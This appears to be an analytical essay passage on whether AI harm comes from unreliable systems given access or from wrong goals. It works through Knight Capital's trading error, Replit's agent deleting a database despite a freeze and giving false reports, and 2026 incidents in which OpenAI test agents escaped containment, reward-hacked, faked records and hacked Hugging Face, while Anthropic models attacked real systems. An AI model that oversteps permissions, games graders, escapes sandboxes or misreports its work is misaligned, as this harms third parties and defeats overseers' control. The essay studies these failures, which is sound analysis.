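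Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control to a very intelligent machine "extremely premature". They reasoned that AI has to work before it can be dangerous by working too well. That was a sound point about timing in 2022, but a system can also work very well at the wrong thing, as the CoastRunners boat did. Some of the failures in their survey are of this kind, because the designers chose the wrong quantity to predict. Their 283 cases show that badly functioning AI does real harm, but the survey does not separate failures caused by a lack of skill from those caused by a wrong target.

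Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marcus that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to change one's environment. But they do not regard accidents as the main hazard. If AI develops like earlier technologies, they expect the most important risks to be inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and similar harms, which arise when people use working systems to advance their own interests. They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" risk. They mean that the risk could still turn out to be large, but nobody yet knows whether it is zero, just as astronomers did not know in early 2025 whether a certain asteroid would hit the Earth.

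Much of their confidence rests on how slowly new technology spreads through the economy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the essayists' later defence from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that many readers find their framework useful for economics but remain unconvinced by their views on safety.

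### Accidents and misuse

Much of the evidence in Marcus's article is about criminals. He quotes at length from a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on how language models could help with phishing emails, impersonation, propaganda and terrorism. He also says that GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and that this could cause mayhem "in the hands of a bad actor". In a June 2023 interview with the news agency AFP, reported in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he described a path to nuclear war that began with people using AI to manipulate markets and a country wrongly blaming Russia.

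These are cases of misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the system helps, whereas in an accident nobody involved wants the harm. Misuse is a third category, separate from capability failures and goal failures. A model that writes a convincing phishing email, for example, has achieved its user's goal, so from the user's point of view it has failed in neither way.

The difference between accidents and misuse matters because greater skill makes accidents rarer but gives criminals better tools. Marcus's examples of misuse support the claim that access matters more than genius, since a fraudster can get by with a mediocre system. Suppose a model sends a million fraudulent emails and 99.9 percent of them fail. The fraudster still has 1,000 victims and loses almost nothing on the rest. But the system's unreliability doesn't harm these victims, so the example doesn't support step 3.

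The remedies differ too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rather strengthen email filters and other defences that also work against human criminals. Those defences would not have prevented the Michigan benefits errors.

### A simple model of harm

For accidents alone, a first estimate of the expected harm is:

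expected harm = number of actions × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers. At first a clerk checks every reply. Later the model sends the replies itself, and later still the company buys a much more reliable model and lets it issue refunds and change accounts. With invented figures:

| What the model may do | Actions a day | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm a day |
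|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies for a clerk | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | $2 | $100 |
| Send replies itself | 100,000 | 1 in 20 | $20 | $100,000 |
| Send replies and change accounts | 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 | $200 | $1,000,000 |

The last model fails a tenth as often as the others but does the most damage. More access raises both the number of actions and the harm each failure can do, while skill mainly affects the failure rate. This makes Marcus's first step more precise and shows how it can fail. If the company had bought the better model without giving it more to do, the expected harm would have fallen by nine tenths.

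The formula gives an average, which can hide the danger when many copies of one model fail together. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day and causing a loss of $1,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a day. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. If they all share a flaw that some rare event triggers, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day the loss is $10 million. The average is the same, but a company with $5 million in the bank would survive the independent failures and not the simultaneous ones.

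A shared failure can also make each loss worse. When one hospital's system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but not if their systems fail at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and loses everyone's data. They accept that this could be catastrophic, and see the concentration of control in one company as the deeper problem.

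Averages are also misleading when a loss is irreversible. After an ordinary accident, people can repair the damage and lower the failure rate, but nobody can do that after a nuclear war. An irreversible disaster with a constant risk of 1 percent a year has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century, even if the average annual loss looks small.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented case of a stupid system with a great deal of access is the router at Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The router was far simpler than any language model. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

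The router received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once used code called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

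In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked. When trading opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it.

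From 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. The loss was only about $115 per trade, so it was large because there were so many trades.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. While looking for the fault, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as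 well.

The Los Angeles Times's *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The damage outside the firm was more limited. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks in which Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some traders at other firms lost money while others gained.

This was purely a capability failure, since nothing in the router could be described as wanting to trade. It strongly supports step 1 of Marcus's argument. It also shows that people can sometimes limit such a system with little effort. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

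### The Replit database, 2025

The second case involves a real AI agent, Replit's coding agent, which writes software that the user describes in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was using it to build an application and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

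When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's own documentation said the restore feature covered database changes.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had complained before the deletion that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He resumed work the day after the deletion. On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

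The kind of failure is harder to identify here. Deleting the database helped nobody, which suggests confusion. The false statement about restoring the data could have been ignorance or fabrication, and Lemkin considered both. The invented data and reports look more like an attempt to appear successful, which would be a goal failure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one user's posts and screenshots. The agent produced its text about panic when asked for an explanation, so that text is not a record of the cause. No one appears to have repeated the task under controlled conditions.

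Marcus's argument hardly depends on whether the agent was confused or pursuing the wrong goal. The agent could delete the data because a tool for developing software had access to a live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two, improve the restore feature and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. The separation would help either way. The incident also shows that the harm from each failure depends heavily on whether it can be undone. The agent reported that it had destroyed months of work, which might have been true if the data could not have been restored.

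### Whether people notice and correct blunders

Neither case settles whether accidents are the *main* hazard, which could mean the source of most harm from AI so far or the most likely route to a catastrophe. Someone could accept every step of Marcus's argument and still think blunders are the less likely route to catastrophe. People can see a blunder, the system does not resist correction, and users harmed by it take away the system's access. A capable system with a wrong goal might hide the problem and resist correction.

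Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense," and they give some evidence that markets and regulators do punish unreliable AI. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo, which had the best safety results and a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit. After the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading.

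But the people who notice an error may be unable to stop it. The people Michigan falsely accused knew at once that the system was wrong but had no power to switch it off. Raji and colleagues describe an Idaho program that cut disabled people's benefits using corrupt data. Staff who reviewed the appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question its results. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams for visas and judged 58 percent of 58,459 tests invalid. The government began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, few of them by disproving the accusation.

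The institutions that relied on these systems were slow to correct them, even though the systems did not resist correction. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to demand reliable performance in minor tasks before they trust a system with important ones. Yet one of their examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it, and Raji and colleagues note that hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

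Speed is another obstacle. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that small faults can combine in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that each event leads quickly to the next and leaves no time to stop and think. Knight's router fits this description well. The old code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server did no harm on their own. Once they combined, the staff had only minutes to understand a fault that had developed over years, and their attempt to fix it made it worse.

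The SEC drew a less fatalistic conclusion from the same facts. It agreed that speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, but added the condition "in the absence of appropriate controls". A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have raised an alarm long before anyone understood the cause. This is a strong reply to the idea that such accidents are inevitable, but it is weaker as reassurance because Knight had already had a chance to learn from an earlier failure. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems treated test data as real prices. It fixed that problem but did not look for others like it.

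Competition may also keep access growing after failures. Lemkin complained bitterly about losing the database but carried on, and SaaStr later reported having built more than a dozen applications with AI tools, which had been used over 800,000 times in total. Replit's annual revenue rate rose from $10 million to $100 million in about six months, according to SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*. This is weaker evidence because most of the growth seems to have come before the deletion, so it shows only how fast an unreliable product can spread.

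That may have been reasonable, because Lemkin had recovered the data and found the tools very useful. People will put up with frequent failures when each does little harm. The worry is that they will be equally tolerant when failures do serious harm, especially if someone else suffers it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often cut corners on safety in that situation, from steamboats to meatpacking, and that regulation stopped this by making companies pay for the harm they caused. They think regulation works best where people can trace the harm to a product, which is easier with car crashes than with social media, whose effects are still in dispute.

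They also exclude military AI from their analysis. This is reasonable in an essay about ordinary business, but it leaves out the setting of Marcus's most alarming example. An army that fears a faster enemy may deploy a system before it has been shown to work, and it has no customers who would stop buying a bad one.

### Whether accidents stay small

The other objection, made in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), is that when a narrow system goes wrong, even dire consequences are "limited in scope", while a generally intelligent system with a badly specified goal would come to see people as a threat. The sphere experiment, in which a skilful agent did far worse than random movement, fits this contrast.

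The worst outcomes are usually hard to reach by luck, which is why most accidents stop well short of them. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten particular steps in the right order, and a confused system has a one in ten chance of taking each step correctly. It will complete the sequence on average once in 10 billion attempts, while a competent system whose goal lies at the end of the sequence will take all ten steps on purpose.

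The same arithmetic explains why the example of the nuclear codes is persuasive. If a system has so much access that one wrong step is enough to cause a catastrophe, the confused system will cause it one time in ten. Catastrophic accidents are less likely when more separate things must go wrong, and people reduce that number whenever they remove a human check or connect one system directly to another. Hägele and colleagues expected AI failures to resemble industrial accidents, some of which have been very large.

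The limit Brookings describes also depends on systems being narrow. Brookings classed GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 as narrow, although people already used such models for many kinds of work. A company in 2026 may use one model to write its code, answer its customers and manage its data, and a flaw in that model can affect all three.

Limits on access work well against a blundering system because it does not try to get round them. A working $2 million limit would have stopped Knight's router at that amount. But a capable system with a wrong goal has a reason to look for a way past the limit, and more skill makes it more likely to find one. Because such a system can also gain access it was not given, Marcus's remedy of controlling what it can reach is less dependable. The argument about accidents, however, does not depend on assumptions about what goals training produces. Accidents have already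 happened many times, and Knight's software, which had no goals, lost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

There is a fairly good case that mediocre systems with power have caused most of the harm from AI so far, though nobody has made a complete count and misuse is also a serious candidate. It is unproven that they are the main hazard when it comes to catastrophes.

### What would decide between them

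Incident lists like the one Raji and colleagues used record failures but not the number of successful actions, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Companies would need to report how many actions their agents take, what the agents can access, and how large each loss was. Accidents are bounded in the way Brookings supposes if the largest losses level off because backups and automatic limits catch the worst of them, but not if those losses keep growing in step with access.

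It would also help to compare losses before and after a company replaces a model with a more capable one and changes nothing else. If the accident theory is right, serious losses should fall. If they instead stay the same or become larger and more alike, that would suggest that the model is pursuing a wrong goal, especially if investigators can reproduce the behaviour under clear instructions. Losses from misuse should be counted separately, because better models would increase them and so hide any fall in accidents.

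The claim that people withdraw access from unreliable systems is the easiest to check. Investigators could compare an agent's permissions before a serious failure and six months after it. They could also record how long the error went uncorrected and whether the person who noticed it could stop the system. Replit's new restrictions would support the claim, while Michigan's two-year delay would be evidence against it.

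Evidence about catastrophes will always be thin. Twenty years without one would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an annual risk of nearly 14 percent. Near misses are more informative, and the most useful detail in them is how the system got its access. In both cases here, people had granted it in advance. If agents often obtain passwords or permissions that nobody meant them to have, as some did in 2026, then people no longer fully control how much access systems have, and the more capable systems will gain the most.

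## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the distinction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into software got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Some commentators treated this as the dangerous kind of goal failure, and others as an ordinary engineering blunder. The records are much fuller than those for the Replit deletion, so we can check which parts of the incident came from missing skill or knowledge and which came from a wrong aim.

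### What happened at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to learn what the models were capable of. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

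The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

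On July 8, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on July 11. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and connected the two events the next day.

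Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

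Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grading worked. For the agents that already had their flags, these days of extra work could not have improved their scores.

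### Skilled means, an unintended aim and a false belief

The agents were clearly skilled. They found software flaws that the makers had not known about, and they divided the work among themselves, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. They were also confused at times. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Some overwrote each other's work, and several appear to have disabled themselves in failed experiments. The group still got far into another company's systems, so agents can be quite confused and still be dangerously competent.

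OpenAI wanted to find out whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, so an honest failure was as useful as a success. The agents instead pursued a passing score by any route. This is reward hacking, as in the boat race, except that the boat's detour earned real points.

This can fairly be called a goal failure even though many of the tasks were impossible, because an agent with an impossible task could still have stopped and reported the problem. Many agents wrote that their task was impossible, so they knew enough to do this. Wijk and colleagues also found that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

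The agents had some awareness that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this belief. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

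Others declined to take part. One noted that agents on the board were taking over Hugging Face's servers and called this clearly unethical. Some objected to odd things. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, although they would have sent the email from a system they had hijacked. No agent is known to have alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it.

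In at least one case, a mistake about authority contributed. An agent had paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had permission. It knew the rule but misjudged who could waive it. Better judgment might have kept this agent out of the attack, so its error was partly a capability failure.

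The agents' false belief about grading was also a capability failure. If they had known how OpenAI graded the test, most would probably have submitted their flags on the first day and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have received false passes on tasks that nobody can solve. Better knowledge would therefore have prevented most of the damage without correcting the agents' aim. Less skilled agents would not have caused that damage either, because they could not have got out and broken into Hugging Face.

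This complicates the classical argument's claim that the harm from a wrong goal grows with competence. Here, one more piece of knowledge would have made the harm smaller and much harder to notice. The incident is best described as a goal failure that a capability failure made worse.

### Whose score?

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing, so "a passing score" does not fully describe the aim. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their task but might show the others how the grader worked. One agent with a very large remaining budget objected that this would forfeit its chance. Under pressure from the others, it decided that its chance was already close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational.

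Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help the others or strengthen the group, with some agents having more than one reason. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the volunteers' behaviour supports the last category. The goal of getting passing scores for the group predicts their actions better than the goal of getting a passing score for themselves.

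Agents also collected passwords and control of computers with no definite plan for using them, because they might be useful to someone later. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that agents with a wide range of goals would do this. But the agents showed no comparable concern for staying in operation, and some accepted what one message called "permadeath" for the sake of an experiment. This is also consistent with the theory, since an agent has a reason to keep running only as long as that serves its goal, but it fits poorly with the idea that the models had acquired a general drive to survive.

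### Where the aim came from

OpenAI searched its training records for earlier signs of this behaviour. Its technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model.

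The specification was at fault in these cases, because the reward depended only on the result, not on how the agent reached it. The message board seems to have had a different origin. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. That resembles goal misgeneralization, but training later rewarded some of the improvised communication too, so the case mixes both routes to a wrong goal.

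Impossible tasks had also appeared in training by accident. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access. It kept trying and eventually attempted to get around the restriction. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

This account is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The rising rates are suggestive, but nobody has shown that a model trained without those rewards would have stayed within its task.

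### Misalignment and negligence

OpenAI blames both its models, whose actions it calls misaligned, and itself, for not applying the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with a product's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning that would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests.

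The hundredfold fall resembles the results of the shutdown tests, in which clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. It shows that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their circumstances, but they may have understood the rules all along, since an instruction can outweigh an aim without removing it. A hundredfold fall may still leave too many failures when a company runs many agents. If one run in ten had previously ended in a break-in, about ten in every 10,000 still would.

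Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company. In an interview for Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that OpenAI had built agents to attack computer systems, trained them to cooperate, and released them in an insecure environment. She thinks the company benefits from talk of models having intentions because it makes the product look powerful and the failure look unavoidable. She pointed out that a nuclear reaction can also get out of control without anyone concluding that the power station was intelligent.

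Khlaaf's case about responsibility is strong. An internal team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. But the developer's negligence doesn't settle what kind of failure the system had. Khlaaf herself said the models were pursuing an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. If that objective differed from the one OpenAI wanted, this is a goal failure as defined here, which requires neither consciousness nor malice.

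Cal Newport, a computer scientist, reached a similar verdict before the full reports appeared. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he argued that the agents had done the kind of thing hacking agents are built to do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. His later essay, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, argues that a language model produces plausible text, which may not respect human norms, so the result can be disastrous when a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Newport compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, whoever attached the trimmer is at fault.

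Comparing the agents to a dog with a trimmer works well for assigning blame but less well for describing behaviour. The dog does damage without aiming at anything, whereas hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same end and looked for another route whenever one was blocked. They also wrote down the norm they were about to break, so the plausible text they produced included the norm. One reader replied to Newport that the incident was essentially the old thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense. That machine doesn't rebel either, since it does exactly what its makers specified.

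Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and culture, objects to words such as "swarm" because they suggest a mind. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* proposes "stochastic flock" instead and describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times. That is nearly right, since one model supplied 95 percent of them. It matters for safety because copies with the same flaws are not independent checks on one another.

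But the copies did not all behave alike. If 90 percent of them join an attack and 10 percent refuse, the error-incoherence is only 0.1, which means the error is mostly systematic. However, the measure is meant for separate runs, and these agents were reading each other's messages. The 90 percent figure also covers only agents that had already spent hours on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so at most a few percent of the total took part in the attack. Many of the others presumably had tasks they could solve or less time to start misbehaving.

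Gary Marcus said in an August 31 interview on American public television that AI systems were clearly getting stronger, partly because developers now run them in loops until they get something right (Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). He was more alarmed by the lack of oversight. One agent had written that its action was "arguably unauthorized", and OpenAI had no system to catch this. Marcus called for industry standards that change with the technology, and for criminal liability when companies ignore them and cause harm.

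Marcus also said that such systems are "fundamentally not actually that smart" and cannot really understand an order not to steal passwords. This is harder to reconcile with the transcripts, because the agent he quoted had correctly applied the idea of authorisation to its own conduct and gone ahead anyway. He could reply that a model can use a word correctly without understanding it. Even so, a deeper understanding might not have stopped an agent that gave the rule so little weight.

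The incident only partly fits his 2023 argument about mediocre AI, because people did not decide everything the agents could reach. OpenAI gave the agents a shared service connected to the internet, and careless users had left Hugging Face passwords where anyone could find them. But the agents used their own skill to exploit these openings and take control of another company's servers.

### Disputes about facts and about words

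Several of these accounts conflict on matters of fact, and the two investigations settle some of the conflicts:

| Claim | What the investigations found |
|---|---|
| The agents' goals were ambiguous (Khlaaf) | The instructions allowed one specified weakness, and the agents discussed this limit extensively |
| OpenAI set an impossible task to see what would happen (Khlaaf) | The test's creators had included impossible tasks by accident, though they knew there were many |
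| The agents broke in to get the solutions (Newport) | This was a motive for some, but most mainly wanted to know how the grading worked |
| Nobody monitored the agents (Khlaaf, Salvaggio) | OpenAI did not monitor their reasoning, but its security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5 |
| OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms (Salvaggio) | It left out its product safeguards but kept restrictions on the network, which the agents overcame |

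The investigations also disagree about the third claim. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues emphasize the grader more. Their account better explains why agents that already had their flags kept going, and OpenAI's own blog post makes the same observation.

Khlaaf thinks METR drew conclusions from too little evidence. She said its investigators had received messages and written reasoning but no system logs, and that written reasoning does not reliably represent what happened. The investigators did lack direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, although their transcripts recorded the agents' actions as well as their reasoning. They also describe other serious limits. They had six days on the premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These reading agents ran on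 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. At least 96 transcripts contained entries faked by the agents under investigation, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grader.

The figures for motives are therefore rough. The central findings are more reliable, because OpenAI knows how it graded the test and has no obvious reason to falsely claim that its models attacked another company and gained nothing from it.

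Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that this was not really a case of AI "running amok". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cited experts who said the models were pursuing the goal people had given them. There is no good evidence that the models went rogue in the sense of turning malicious or forming a private plan for the future, but they did knowingly exceed what the developers allowed hundreds of times.

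### Anthropic's agents on real systems

Anthropic's models attacked real systems in the same period, for a different reason. On July 30 the company disclosed that several models had gained unauthorised access during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

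The models had orders to attack a target and were wrong about whether it was real. This was partly a failure of knowledge, like booking a flight to the wrong San Jose, but the false belief does not fully explain their behaviour. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models never stopped working on the exercise they had been given, did not coordinate and did not hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop.

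In Anthropic's tests, people had left the connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out. The Anthropic incidents are therefore a better example of Marcus's point that access can matter more than intelligence. Skill still played a part, since Mythos 5 managed to upload a malicious package to a public software library, as The Next Web reports.

The incidents provide less evidence about the models' aims, because the models had instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But Mythos 5, like many of OpenAI's agents, recognised a reason to stop and carried on. This suggests the readiness to do so is not limited to one company's models, though the evidence for Claude comes from a single edited transcript.

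### Predictions about stronger systems

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack was a major warning and possibly the last. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal opinion, separate from the investigation, and Khlaaf rejected it outright. No scale exists for measuring such a distance. The attack showed that copies of a model can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the records suggests they had a goal that would have lasted beyond it.

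It is unknown whether the agents would have done something worse for the same score, and the investigators had agreed not to address that question. It may stay unanswered for the main model, because OpenAI has restricted access to it, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could rerun it with different instructions. Researchers in the shutdown dispute used such reruns to distinguish confusion from a wrong goal.

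A stronger model given an impossible task might recognise the problem sooner and report it, especially if its training had rewarded doing so. Or it might guess the grading rule correctly and submit a false answer without needing to break into anything. Neither would produce a public incident, so testers couldn't tell from a fall in incidents which was happening. They could find out by deliberately including impossible tasks in their tests. An honest model can't pass one, so every pass would be evidence of cheating or a mistake in the test.
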